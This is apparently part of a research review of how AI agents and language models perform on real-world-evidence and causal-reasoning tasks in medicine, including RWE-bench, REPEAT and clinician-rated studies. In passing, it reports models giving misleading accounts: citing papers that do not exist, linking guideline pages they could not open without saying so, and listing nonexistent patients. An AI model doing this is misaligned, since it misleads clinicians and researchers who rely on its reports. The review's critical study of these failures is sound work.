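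In a blind review, experts could judge human and AI analyses mixed together, without knowing which were which and without treating anyone's estimate as the correct answer. However, a reviewer who sees one sound analysis can't tell whether the agent picked it from a hundred because of its result. Reviewers may also favor conventional designs. In the human study, researchers scored other teams' designs without seeing the results, and gave the highest marks to teams with moderate views on immigration. Borjas and Breznau suggest this may be because those teams used more ordinary designs, which tended to confirm the original null result. Giving reviewers the code and data would expose more errors, but would take much more of their time.

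Reporting all the analyses deals with selection directly. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications that had passed AI review, of which 71% gave a negative effect. They then measured how unusual a reported result t is among the results T in this collection:

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}

If 1% of the specifications gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, m would be 0.02. For 13.5% of the human estimates, m was below 0.05, compared with an expected 5% if people's results were typical of the collection. This suggests that people reported unusual results selectively, but a low m doesn't make an analysis wrong, because the team may have noticed something that most of the agents missed.

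The m-value also depends on what the collection includes, so adding many versions of one method would change it. About a fifth of the human specifications used model types that the agents never tried. Gao and Xiao found a similar gap in their finance study, where 58% of human teams used an approach based on relative changes and none of the 150 agents did.

Gao and Xiao have one agent list the possible choices and another remove the invalid ones before anyone computes an estimate. They applied this method to ten published papers. In one, the conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the paper's definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative. The definition therefore matters, but which one is right depends on what the researchers wanted to know, so a benchmark's designers have to specify the estimand before they can count either answer as wrong.

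## Repeating medical studies on hospital records: RWE-bench

Medical researchers who analyse existing patient records also have to settle on an estimand. Many now do so with target trial emulation, the method in Netflix's oci-agent, which imitates a randomised trial using the records. RWE-bench tests the practical side of research on patient records. It gives an agent the methods of a published study and access to the hospital database, and checks whether the agent gets the same results. ("RWE" stands for real-world evidence, meaning evidence from ordinary care rather than from trials.)

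### From a clinical question to a result

Suppose researchers want to know whether an existing drug could prevent Alzheimer's disease. In the trial described in *High-throughput target trial emulation for Alzheimer’s disease drug repurposing with real-world data*, participants would be at least 50 years old, with mild cognitive impairment, no history of Alzheimer's and no previous use of the drug. The protocol also has to specify the treatments to compare, when follow-up starts, the outcome, and the contrast between the groups.

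The next step is to build the cohort, the group of patients whose records the study will use. The researchers translated "mild cognitive impairment" into a list of diagnosis codes. To approximate "no history of Alzheimer's", they required at least a year of earlier records and no Alzheimer's or related dementia in the previous five years. It is easy to make mistakes in these translations, such as leaving out a code that some doctors use and so excluding their patients from the study.

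In the analysis, the researchers have to adjust for confounders, for instance with propensity scores, because nobody assigned the treatments at random. The result is often a ratio with a 95% interval. For example, a hazard ratio of 0.80 for death means that treated patients die at 80% of the rate of untreated ones.

Fixing the start of follow-up prevents a mistake called immortal time bias. *HbA1c-based personalization of glucose management in critical illness* gives this as a reason for choosing the method. Suppose 100 patients enter intensive care, where a drug with no effect is available from the second day. Ten die on the first day. Half of the other 90 get the drug, and nine in each half die later. An analyst who groups patients by whether they ever got the drug will find that 9 of 45 treated patients died (20%), compared with 19 of 55 untreated patients (35%). The drug seems to save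 lives because patients had to survive the first day to get it. If follow-up starts on the second day, with the 90 survivors, the death rate is 20% in both groups.

If treatment can start at any point in a window of several days, a patient's group is unknown at the start of the window. *Early albumin administration and mortality in ICU patients with heart failure* therefore copies each patient into every group. The study drops a copy when the patient's treatment stops matching that copy's group, and gives the remaining copies extra weight to make up for the dropped ones.

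None of this supplies information that the records lack. *Feasibility of Using Real-World Data to Replicate Clinical Trial Evidence* examined US trials published in leading journals in 2017 and found that studies of health records and insurance claims could feasibly have replaced only 15% of them. None of the 75 trials of products without regulatory approval could have been replaced, since patients rarely get such products in ordinary care.

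### What the agent has to do

For *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) searched 1,374 articles and kept 162 open-access studies that used the same version of MIMIC-IV. This database holds anonymised records of almost 300,000 patients who came to the emergency department or intensive care unit of a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019.

For each study, the agent gets the background and methods, from which the researchers removed anything that gave away the results. It has to query the database, build the cohort, run the analysis in R and answer questions about the findings in the study's abstract. The first question is multiple choice, such as whether low blood albumin was associated with more deaths, fewer deaths or neither. If the agent answers correctly, it gets a follow-up question about the numbers. It has one attempt at each question. Because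 the follow-up appears only after a correct answer, the agent can use that answer to check whether its numbers point in the right direction.

Unlike CausalReasoningBenchmark, RWE-bench doesn't require the agent to work out the research design. Not all the studies estimate the effect of a treatment. One compares four groups of patients with an irregular heartbeat, divided by an index of blood sugar, blood fat and body weight, which a doctor couldn't assign to patients. A high score would show that an agent can carry out an analysis someone else has described, whether or not that analysis supports a causal conclusion.

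### When two results agree

The benchmark doesn't require the agent to reproduce the published number. Let r be the published ratio with interval [l, u], and r̂ the agent's ratio with interval [l̂, û]. The two agree if

(r̂ − 1)(r − 1) > 0, and 1 ∈ [l̂, û] exactly when 1 ∈ [l, u]

A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. The first condition therefore requires the ratios to be both above 1 or both below 1, and the second requires either both or neither to be statistically significant.

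Suppose a study reported a ratio of 0.80 (0.68–0.94) and the agent gets 0.90 (0.79–1.03). Both ratios are below 1, so the direction matches. But the answer fails because only the published interval excludes 1, even though 0.90 lies inside that interval. An agent that reported 0.50 (0.40–0.62) would pass, although its interval doesn't overlap with the published one. The rule makes sense for a reader who only wants to know whether the treatment seems to work, but it is a poor measure of how accurately the agent repeated the analysis.

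For p-values, the agent's must fall on the same side of 0.05 as the published one.

### Why whole studies are harder than single questions

A study counts as a success only if the agent gets every multiple-choice question right and every ratio and p-value agrees. The 162 studies contain 1,021 such items, or about six each. An agent that got each item right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed on about 53% (0.9⁶) of studies with six items.

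The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4, got 71.2% of the multiple-choice questions, 60.3% of the ratios and 55.7% of the p-values right. If its errors were independent, it would succeed on about 5% of studies with a typical mix of items. It actually succeeded on 39.9%, so its errors must cluster. The scoring partly explains this, because a wrong choice locks the questions that follow. The choice of patients probably explains more of it, since an agent that selects the right ones has a good chance at every result and will otherwise get most of them wrong.

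Longer studies were still harder. On the 32 studies with at least nine items, no agent succeeded more than 22.9% of the time.

### Results by model and scaffold

Li and colleagues ran six models in up to three scaffolds, three times per study. "Finished" in the table means the agent answered every question it could see.

| Model | Scaffold | Finished | Ratios that agree | Whole study right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
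| Claude Sonnet 4 | RWEAgent | 99.4% | 60.3% | 39.9% |
| o4-mini | RWEAgent | 80.5% | 51.4% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands | 96.9% | 53.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | MLAB | 82.1% | 50.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | RWEAgent | 88.1% | 47.0% | 30.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | RWEAgent | 95.1% | 49.3% | 30.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | RWEAgent | 93.6% | 48.9% | 29.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | OpenHands | 91.4% | 47.5% | 29.4% |
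| GPT-4.1 | MLAB | 33.1% | 16.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RWEAgent | 31.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenHands | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 finished nearly every study but got only 40% of them entirely right. A researcher who had no published answer to compare with would have received complete results with nothing to show which were right. Finishing is also easier than it sounds, because an agent that fails a multiple-choice question has fewer questions left to answer.

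GPT-4.1 succeeded on 30.9% of studies in one scaffold and 1.2% in another. In OpenHands, a general coding scaffold, it often submitted its first answer, asked whether it should continue, and stopped. Its 65.4% finishing rate is hard to reconcile with this and with its score of 3.6% on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would have scored at least 25%. In MLAB it kept rechecking its database connection because the scaffold had dropped the earlier checks from its memory, and it often ran out of steps. Neither problem has much to do with medicine or statistics. Li and colleagues adapted RWEAgent after an earlier scaffold did poorly on these tasks, which may have given it an advantage over the other two.

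All six models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current agents can do. The ways they failed are more likely than the scores to apply to newer agents.

### Did the agents study the right patients?

Each agent had to submit a list of its patients before answering any questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B couldn't always build one, and in 27 cases its list included patients who didn't exist. Li and colleagues had GPT-5 check up to 100 patients on each of the other lists against the study's criteria, and rejected a list if more than 80% of those patients seemed ineligible. Removing the rejected lists lowered most agents' success rates by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

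This test is lenient, since a cohort would pass even if three-quarters of its patients didn't belong in it. It also can't detect eligible patients whom the agent left out. So some of the successes may come from analyses of the wrong patients, and the test can't show how many.

Some questions about eligibility have no clear answer. One study excluded patients with "malignant cancer", and models differed on whether to exclude patients with a code for a personal history of breast cancer. A patient cured by surgery ten years ago arguably doesn't have cancer. An agent that keeps such patients may depart from the original study without having made a mistake.

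### What human teams achieve

No human analysts took RWE-bench, but the REPEAT project suggests how they might perform. In *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* (2022), Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues spent three years repeating 150 published studies with the same databases the original researchers used. Each team included a faculty member and a trained research scientist, with a programmer if needed. A colleague blacked out the results before the team read the paper.

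Most results were close to the originals. In the comparative studies, the original ratio divided by the repeated one had a median of 1.0, with the middle half of the studies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the extremes at 0.3 and 2.1. The two estimates pointed in the same direction 82% of the time. When Wang and colleagues also required the 95% intervals to be on the same side of 1, agreement fell to 61%.

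That last criterion is close to RWE-bench's rule, and possibly stricter, depending on how one treats pairs in which neither result is significant. In the example above, 0.80 divided by 0.90 is 0.89, which is just outside the range of the middle half, so the failing agent's error was not unusual by the standard of these teams.

The main difficulty was that papers left out details of their methods, such as how they defined the outcome. The researchers checked 250 papers for six groups of details in comparative studies and five in descriptive ones. Only three papers made every group clear. One breast-cancer study reported that 97% of its patients scored zero on a modified index of other illnesses. The researchers got 12% with the standard index, which counts the breast cancer itself. When they guessed that the study had removed cancer from the index, the figure rose only to 74%. In another case,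 the data provider had added older and sicker patients to past years of the database, so the researchers could not have reproduced the original death rates even from a perfect description.

REPEAT's teams tried to match one main result per study, so their 61% is better compared with Claude Sonnet 4's 60.3% on single ratios than with the 39.9% on whole studies. Getting a whole study right means matching several results, including the main one. If human teams did as well on RWE-bench as on REPEAT, they would succeed on at most about 61% of the studies, and probably fewer. The 39.9% looks much better compared with that ceiling than with 100%.

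The near-tie on single results doesn't show that the agent matched the experts. Li and colleagues checked that every study used the same version of MIMIC-IV and supplied some details that the papers had omitted, while Wang and colleagues' teams had to guess such details. The follow-up questions also indicated to the agents when they were on the right track. On the other hand, the agents had at most two hours per study, and the 60.3% seems to count locked questions as wrong. A fair comparison would give a few of the expert teams the same 162 tasks.

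A result can match a published paper and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues note that they could closely reproduce some flawed studies because the papers described their flawed methods clearly.

### Claude and the eye-disease data

A smaller study shows where an analysis goes wrong. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, used data on 7,802 eyes treated for wet macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. An earlier paper had analysed the data and published its code. The researchers gave the data to Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the paper or the code, in three versions of the task:

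- propose research questions;
- write an analysis plan for three stated outcomes and carry it out;
- carry out a plan that the researchers had written.

They ran each version three times in each of three products (a chat window, a coding tool and a more autonomous assistant), for 27 runs in all.

All nine plans named the right statistical methods. But in seven of the nine runs that followed, Claude's code left out 184 of the 5,978 eyes in the first outcome's cohort because it used a strict inequality where the reference code did not. Independent runs repeated the error exactly, so comparing them would not have exposed it.

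Supplying a detailed plan corrected the cohort in seven of the eight runs that finished, but it also led to a new mistake. All eight runs included the number of injections in the main model, although the plan said to leave it out and explained why. Doctors decide on injections after treatment has begun, partly in response to how the eye is doing, so adjusting for their number, like adjusting for a mediator, can hide part of what the analyst wants to measure. In the reference analysis, each extra five letters that a patient could read at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 43% (a hazard ratio of 1.434). Half of these runs got hazard ratios between 1.22 and 1.26, while the rest came close to the reference value despite the mistake.

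In one run, Claude cut the follow-up into too many intervals, which inflated the concordance statistic to 0.867, compared with 0.749 in the reference. This statistic measures how well a model ranks eyes by how soon they reach the outcome, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the same run, Claude concluded that patients with better initial vision kept good vision for a shorter time, and it offered an explanation even though it called the result paradoxical. In another run, it reported that one drug was superior on an outcome where the original paper had found no difference. The written summaries from these two runs would have misled a clinician. Of the other 15 summaries, eight were satisfactory on every criterion and seven had smaller problems.

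Some of the marked errors are less serious. Five runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter instead of 1.434 per five letters. This is the same finding in a different unit, since 1.075⁵ = 1.436.

The reference analysis also had faults. It treated two eyes of the same patient as unrelated, and some variables violated the model's assumption that their effects stay constant over time. In the original runs, Claude made the same omissions and never tested the assumption, though one plan mentioned it. When the researchers later asked for diagnostic checks, Claude did them in 17 of 18 runs. Scoring an agent against a published analysis would not have revealed any of this.

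Claude could recall some of the original paper's findings, including the cohort of 5,978 eyes, but it reported the 5,794 that its own code produced, which is good evidence that it did the analysis rather than remembering the results. The study has no human comparison and covers one cleaned dataset, so the number of errors matters less than their kind. Nearly all the errors were in the code, and although one script crashed and one run failed completely, most errors produced no warning.

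### Letting the model fill in the form

If agents write good plans but faulty code, it may help to stop them writing the code. *From study design to executable code* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes THESEUS, a system built on this principle. A language model reads a description of a target trial emulation and fills in a structured form. The researcher checks the form, and fixed rules turn it into an R script that uses established statistical packages. The model never writes the formula, so it can't misplace a weight as Codex did in its contest entries.

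The researchers tested eight models on 30 published studies, half of which had used the same family of software tools. They scored four parts of the form: the study period, the follow-up window, the propensity-score adjustment and the outcome model. Average accuracy was 93% to 97% for the studies that had used the tools and 82% to 95% for the others. The models were least accurate on the follow-up window, scoring as low as 53% for studies that had not used the tools. Papers describe this window in many ways, and a phrase like "during treatment" doesn't specify whether a death the day after the last dose counts.

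As in RWE-bench, average accuracy on the parts of a study is higher than the rate of getting a whole study right. On the 15 studies from outside the software family, GPT-5.5 got the four parts right in 14, 13, 15 and 15 studies respectively, so it got all four right in 12 or 13.

The test also leaves out much of the work. Kim and colleagues selected the relevant passages by hand and excluded studies whose methods the software doesn't support. The models didn't define cohorts, which the researchers call one of the most laborious steps, and nobody compared the resulting estimates with the published ones. To test for memorised answers, the researchers altered the designs in the first 15 studies. GPT-5.5 got all 30 altered versions right, so its answers evidently came from the text.

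EmulatRx covers the whole process with five agents, according to Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design*. A "Trialist" extracts the design from earlier trials, an "Informatician" finds matching patients, a "Clinician" checks that the design makes medical sense, a "Statistician" estimates the effect, and a "Supervisor" coordinates them. A human expert can interrupt and correct any of them. The university reports that the system reproduced many known treatment effects, in conditions from septic shock to Parkinson's disease, but it doesn't say how many or how close the estimates were, so the result can't be compared with RWE-bench's 39.9% or REPEAT's 61%.

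*TrialGenie* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the system, with the same five agents. If too many patients lack a measurement, the Informatician agent can ask the Clinician agent for a substitute or for different eligibility criteria. Human teams do this too, but each change can alter the estimand. The system also searches for the eligibility criteria that most affect the result and for subgroups that respond differently. These searches are useful for generating ideas for a trial, but searching so many possibilities makes it more likely that a striking result will arise by chance, so the trial still has to test the idea. A later section describes how physicians judged the answers of ChatRWD, another system of this kind.

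### People and models drawing causal diagrams

In RWE-bench, the agent gets the variables to adjust for from the published methods, but for a new question someone has to choose them. Ahsen, Kittani and colleagues compared people and models on this step in *Leveraging Generative AI for Interpretable Clinical Decision Making Through Causal Graphs*. Three teams at a healthcare conference, none with formal training in causal inference, drew causal graphs for the effect of steroids on deaths from COVID-19. A year later, four models did the same. The researchers then used each graph to choose the adjustment variables and estimated the effect in the records of about 2,000 patients from New York.

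The researchers used RECOVERY, a large randomised trial, as the reference. For each of three levels of severity, they resampled the patients 500 times and counted how often the estimate fell inside the trial's 95% interval.

| Graph | Variables adjusted for | Estimates inside the trial's interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13 | 62.4% |
| Team 1 | 5 | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 61.3% |
| Age only | 1 | 59.7% |
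| Team 2 | 5 | 59.3% |
| Team 3 | 4 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus | 9 | 57.3% |

Adjusting for age alone did better than four of the seven graphs. Every graph scored zero for the most severely ill patients, for whom the trial had found that steroids cut deaths by about a third. Those estimates were biased, perhaps by a confounder missing from the data, and no choice of recorded variables removed the bias. The test is therefore a weak way to tell good graphs from bad ones, so the similar scores of people and models don't show that they reason equally well.

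Ahsen and colleagues report that o3 beat the age-only graph with a p-value of 0.032. They calculated the p-value by treating the 1,500 resampled estimates as if they were independent. With enough resampling, that method would make almost any difference significant, so the p-value is little evidence that o3 is really better.

The ratings are more informative. Three clinicians rated each arrow from 0 (no plausible causal path) to 3 (strong evidence) without knowing who had drawn it. The models' arrows averaged 2.37 and those from people with no causal training averaged 2.38, so the clinicians found them about equally believable, though matching untrained people is a modest standard. The ratings also don't penalise a graph for missing arrows.

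The models also tried the same task without graphs, writing their own analyses. Between 1% and 37% of those estimates fell inside the trial's interval. Ahsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the graphs, but the graph-based analyses also ran on a prepared statistical pipeline, which could explain most of the gain. The models' own code mishandled the daily records and introduced immortal time bias. Three of the six researchers work for the company that makes the graph-drawing platform.

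### Can a model supply the confounders?

In *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, Aziz and Brookhart (2025) asked GPT-4o and o1 for 15 causal graphs of the effect of statins on heart disease. They checked each graph for seven factors from a standard risk score: age, gender, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes. Race was missing from every graph, and seven of the graphs had all six of the other factors.

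Some graphs also left out cholesterol, a worse omission for this question because high cholesterol is a main reason for prescribing statins. One graph included it but drew arrows in both directions between cholesterol and statins. Doctors do prescribe statins for high cholesterol, and statins then lower it, but a causal graph can't contain a loop. The graph needs separate variables for cholesterol before treatment, which is a confounder, and cholesterol afterwards, which is a mediator. An analyst should adjust only for the first.

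The models' references were unreliable. In one run, four of the ten papers that GPT-4o cited didn't exist, and it cited two of the six real ones with a wrong name, year or title.

A risk score is an imperfect reference for checking the graphs, because it lists predictors of heart disease, and a predictor is a confounder only if it also influences who gets the treatment. The check also does not penalize wrong arrows. The test was easy in one respect, because statins are among the best-studied drugs in the world, and it is dated because both models are now old. Still, the check revealed that race was missing, which comparing the fifteen graphs with one another would not have done, as with the shared errors in CausalDS.

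## Clinicians rating causal answers: laboratory tests and HIV drugs

Clinicians can rate both a model's causal graphs and its answers. Two studies by overlapping teams asked language models medical questions at all three of Pearl's levels. CLadder's questions also cover the three levels, but its correct answers come from a causal model, which neither medical study had. In one medical study, medically trained raters decided which answers were correct. In the other, language models wrote both the questions and the answer key, and experts rated the result.

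### Three questions about one patient

*Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and Llama 3.2, a small open model, on 99 questions about eight common blood tests, with 33 questions for each level. Four raters marked each answer as correct or incorrect and scored its reasoning from 1 (highly reliable) to 5 (highly unreliable).

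One set of questions was about an elderly man's creatinine, a marker of kidney function:

| Question | GPT-o1: raters who agreed | GPT-o1: reasoning | Llama 3.2: raters who agreed | Llama 3.2: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association: is it higher than a younger woman's? | 4 of 4 | 1–2 | 2 of 4 | Mixed |
| Intervention: what if he drinks more water? | 4 of 4 | 1–2 | 4 of 4 | One score of 5 |
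| Counterfactual: what if he had been female? | 3 of 4 | 1–3 | 2 of 4 | Mixed |

The last question is ambiguous. Men tend to have more creatinine because they have more muscle, and it is unclear whether the imagined woman has as much muscle as this man. A rater could have disagreed with GPT-o1 because they thought its medical reasoning was wrong or because they read the question differently.

The ratings for LDL cholesterol are more troubling because all four raters agreed with two answers that seem to conflict. GPT-o1 answered that quitting smoking has no direct, immediate effect on LDL, while Llama predicted that quitting would lower another man's LDL. The raters also gave Llama's reasoning the best possible score. The two answers might both be right if the effect is delayed, but the raters had only the plausible mechanism given with each answer and no outside reference, such as trials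 of smoking cessation, to check it against.

Many of the questions also need less causal reasoning than their labels suggest. One patient was a 61-year-old woman who smoked and had an HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, of 8.2. The models had to predict how it would change if she quit, and whether it would still be 8.2 if she had never smoked. A true counterfactual requires reasoning from this particular woman's outcome, but anyone who knows that smoking raises HbA1c can answer both questions without doing that.

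### What the laboratory figures measure

The preprint's abstract by Bhasuran and colleagues gives a specificity of 0.93 for GPT-o1 and 0.80 for Llama, but their results table gives 0.70 and 0.62. The table is almost certainly right, since it lists 0.93 and 0.80 as the two models' sensitivity on counterfactual questions. The reported AUROC also supports the table. For yes-or-no judgements, AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. GPT-o1's sensitivity was 0.90, so the table's specificity gives (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80, which matches the reported AUROC.

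These figures measure how closely each rater agreed with the majority of the four raters, not how often a model was right. Sensitivity is the share of majority-accepted answers that an individual rater also accepted, and specificity is the share of majority-rejected answers that the rater also rejected. If all four raters had agreed on which answers were wrong, both would be 1, even if half of GPT-o1's answers were wrong. The scores therefore show only that the raters agreed with one another somewhat more about GPT-o1 than about Llama.

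The share of answers that most raters accepted is a better guide to accuracy. For the two models together, it was 159 of 198, or 80%:

| Level | Accepted | Rejected | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 45 of 66 | 8 | 13 |
| Intervention | 60 of 66 | 6 rejected or tied | |
| Counterfactual | 54 of 66 | 3 | 9 |

By this count, both models did worst on association, supposedly the easiest level, although Bhasuran and colleagues conclude that they did worst on counterfactuals. Some of the association questions were poorly posed. One was whether a 54-year-old smoker with an HbA1c of 6.2 has a higher level than a 24-year-old non-smoker whose level isn't given. Llama answered no, and most raters accepted this, although 6.2 is above the normal range and most healthy 24-year-olds would have a lower level.

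The researchers also report almost no agreement (0.04) on counterfactual questions with the answer "altered outcome", and treat this as a sign of how difficult such questions are. But the raters mostly agreed about counterfactual answers. The 0.04 fits a comparison of the two models' labels, because matching labels on one of the 24 such questions would give about 0.04. On the question about the woman who had never smoked, GPT-o1 answered "altered outcome" and Llama answered "decrease". These are the same prediction, but a comparison of labels would count them as a disagreement.

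### When 90% agreement is no better than chance

Suppose two raters judge 100 answers. Both accept 90 of them, and each rejects 5 that the other accepts. They agree on 90% of the answers, even though there is no answer that both reject.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p_o be the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Each rater accepts 95 answers. If they did so at random, they would both accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the answers and both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so p_e is 0.905. Then:

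κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so these raters agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. If they had both accepted 50 answers and both rejected 40, with the same ten disagreements, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be about 0.80.

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. It takes p_o as the share of all pairs of raters who agree, and calculates p_e from how often the raters as a group gave each answer. Both medical studies used Conger's kappa, a variant that allows for some raters being more lenient than others and is identical to Cohen's kappa when there are only two raters.

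The laboratory study's published counts allow a rough estimate of Fleiss' kappa, if all four raters judged every answer. On the association questions, pairs of raters agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 60% expected by chance, for a kappa of about 0.08. On the counterfactual questions, the figures are 74% and 71%, for a kappa of about 0.10. Conger's kappa might be somewhat higher.

When most answers are right, even careful raters have few errors to agree about, and a handful of disagreements can push kappa close to zero. But the ratings are still poor evidence about *which* answers were wrong, and so about the kinds of question on which a model fails. Mixing in some answers with known errors would show whether the raters can spot them.

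### An exam written by the models

Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, tested models with questions about HIV drugs, which patients often take alongside other medicines. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B a long prompt that explained Pearl's levels, included sample questions and asked for scenarios about drug interactions. Each model wrote 30 scenarios, ten per level, each with a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Seven model versions then answered each of the 60 questions five times, using a short prompt that didn't mention Pearl.

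If these answers are used as a key, a model that disagrees with them may be right. In one scenario, a patient with a history of muscle disease takes the HIV drug bictegravir and is about to start atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The question is whether this would increase the risk of muscle damage. The key's answer is no, because the two drugs don't interact, but atorvastatin can damage muscles on its own. With the short prompt, 47 of 50 answers were yes, and the scoring counted all 47 as errors.

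The model that wrote the answer key probably followed its instructions too closely, since the prompt was all about interactions. In another case, GPT-4o answered that dolutegravir, another HIV drug, raises simvastatin levels and therefore the risk of muscle pain. One of the experts wrote that there is no such interaction.

The counterfactual questions had a further flaw. In one, a patient with epilepsy had seizures after starting phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, while taking elvitegravir for HIV. The question was whether the patient would have avoided the seizures without phenytoin or with a different epilepsy drug. This combines two alternatives that could have different answers. The answer key says yes, because elvitegravir can lower the level of phenytoin in the blood. That would be a reason to choose a different epilepsy drug, but not a reason to think that the patient would have had fewer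 seizures with no epilepsy drug at all.

A yes or no answer is often too crude for such questions. Suppose that 3% of patients like the one with muscle disease would develop muscle damage with atorvastatin and 1% without it, and that the drug never prevents such damage. Then two-thirds of the patients who developed it on the drug would have avoided it without the drug, so the best answer for one such patient is "probably". About 10% of the models' answers were ambiguous, and for these the researchers either asked for a plain yes or no or classified the answer by hand. One ambiguous answer, arguably better than a yes or no, was that liver damage has many causes, so nobody could be certain that the patient would have avoided it without a particular drug.

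Prosperi and colleagues considered asking experts to write the questions, but decided against it because they wanted to test whether models could imagine realistic scenarios and because an expert-written test would have measured only accuracy. These are fair reasons to have models write the scenarios, but not to score other models against the answers. The researchers acknowledge that the answer key may be unreliable and that their results are about consistency rather than correctness. Experts could have corrected the key first, as the researchers suggest for a later study.

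### Consistent and possibly wrong

Agreement was highest between a model's repeated answers to the same question. Kappa ranged from 0.32 for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. Agreement between different models was much lower, with kappa ranging from 0.04 to 0.52 for pairs from different families. Agreement with the key ranged from 0.15 to 0.41.

Llama 3.3 agreed most with itself (0.96) and least with the key (0.15) in the same set-up, even though it had written half of the key. Its answers hardly varied between runs but changed a great deal when the short prompt replaced the long one. So repeating a question is a weak test of whether the answer is right, as the repeated runs in CausalDS also showed. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested models on 150 medical exam questions, adds that models can answer consistently, and even agree with each other, while their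 reasoning differs or their explanations are constructed afterwards.

The next table compares the three levels. The first two rows show how far kappa was above or below its overall value, on average across models.

| | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' agreement with themselves | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Models' agreement with the key | +0.12 | +0.01 | −0.12 |
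| GPT-4o's agreement with itself, given a document | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3's agreement with itself, given a document | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Experts' agreement (Kendall's W) | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Experts' average score out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.37 |

Agreement with the answer key fell most clearly from one level to the next. Weaker reasoning could explain this, but so could a less reliable key, since the counterfactual questions were the ones with double negatives and bundled alternatives. The decline isn't universal, because when Llama 3.3 had a document to read, its answers were most consistent on counterfactual questions.

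The documents were HIV guidelines or papers on drug interactions. They lowered GPT-4o's overall agreement with itself from 0.77 to 0.68 and Llama 3.3's from 0.96 to 0.78, and they did not improve either model's agreement with the key.

### Links that the models could not open

The long prompt also listed three web pages of HIV guidelines and asked the models to review them "if you can access online content". The models had no internet access, but neither mentioned this. Llama 3.3 cited a guidelines page in every explanation, with a working link, while GPT-4o cited nothing. Both models supplied a summary of the pages when the researchers asked for one, but when asked directly whether they could go online, both correctly answered that they couldn't.

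Prosperi and colleagues call this hallucination, which seems too strong for GPT-4o. The prompt asked for the pages to be read only if the model had access, and GPT-4o never claimed to have read them. Llama's citations are worse because they could lead a doctor to think someone has checked the claim. Both models had probably seen the guidelines in training, so some of the cited claims may well be in them. Opening each link to see whether the page supports the claim would be a more useful test.

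### What the experts thought of the scenarios

Three physicians and three doctors of pharmacy rated all 60 scenarios, along with their answers and explanations. They used a scale from 1 (nonsensical or wrong) to 5 (highly sound and accurate), the reverse of the laboratory study's. The average rating was 3.42, and a rating of 3 means naive or only partly satisfactory. Several experts objected that the scenarios did not reflect clinical practice. Some scenarios involved drugs that doctors should no longer prescribe, or pairs that nobody would combine. Other scenarios included warnings against combinations that doctors use routinely, such as dolutegravir with the tuberculosis drug rifampin.

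Kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as being as different as a 1 and a 5, so the researchers measured the experts' agreement with Kendall's W, which compares rankings. Each of m raters ranks n items, and one adds up the ranks that each item received. If S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, then without ties:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Suppose three raters rank three answers. Two rank them 1, 2, 3 and the third ranks them 2, 1, 3. The rank totals are 4, 5 and 9, with an average of 6, so S = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14 and W = (12 × 14) / (9 × 24) = 0.78. If all three raters had given the same ranking, W would be 1.

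W isn't affected by how lenient raters are, so a rater who scores three answers 1, 2 and 3 counts as agreeing perfectly with one who scores them 3, 4 and 5. It also isn't corrected for chance, and six raters who ranked at random would average a W of 1/6, or 0.17. The experts' 0.33 on counterfactuals is therefore closer to chance than it looks, and corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.2 between two experts' rankings. With 20 scenarios per level, the differences between levels are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.36 to 0.69 for association and 0.20 to 0.46 for counterfactuals.

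The rating scale caused some of the disagreement. A single score had to cover the realism of the scenario, the answer and the reasoning, and the experts disagreed about whether a correct but clinically pointless question should score higher than a simpler, more realistic one. On the muscle-damage counterfactual, all but one of the experts gave the answer key's "no" a high score. The other expert said that focusing only on interactions was flawed enough to justify a low score.

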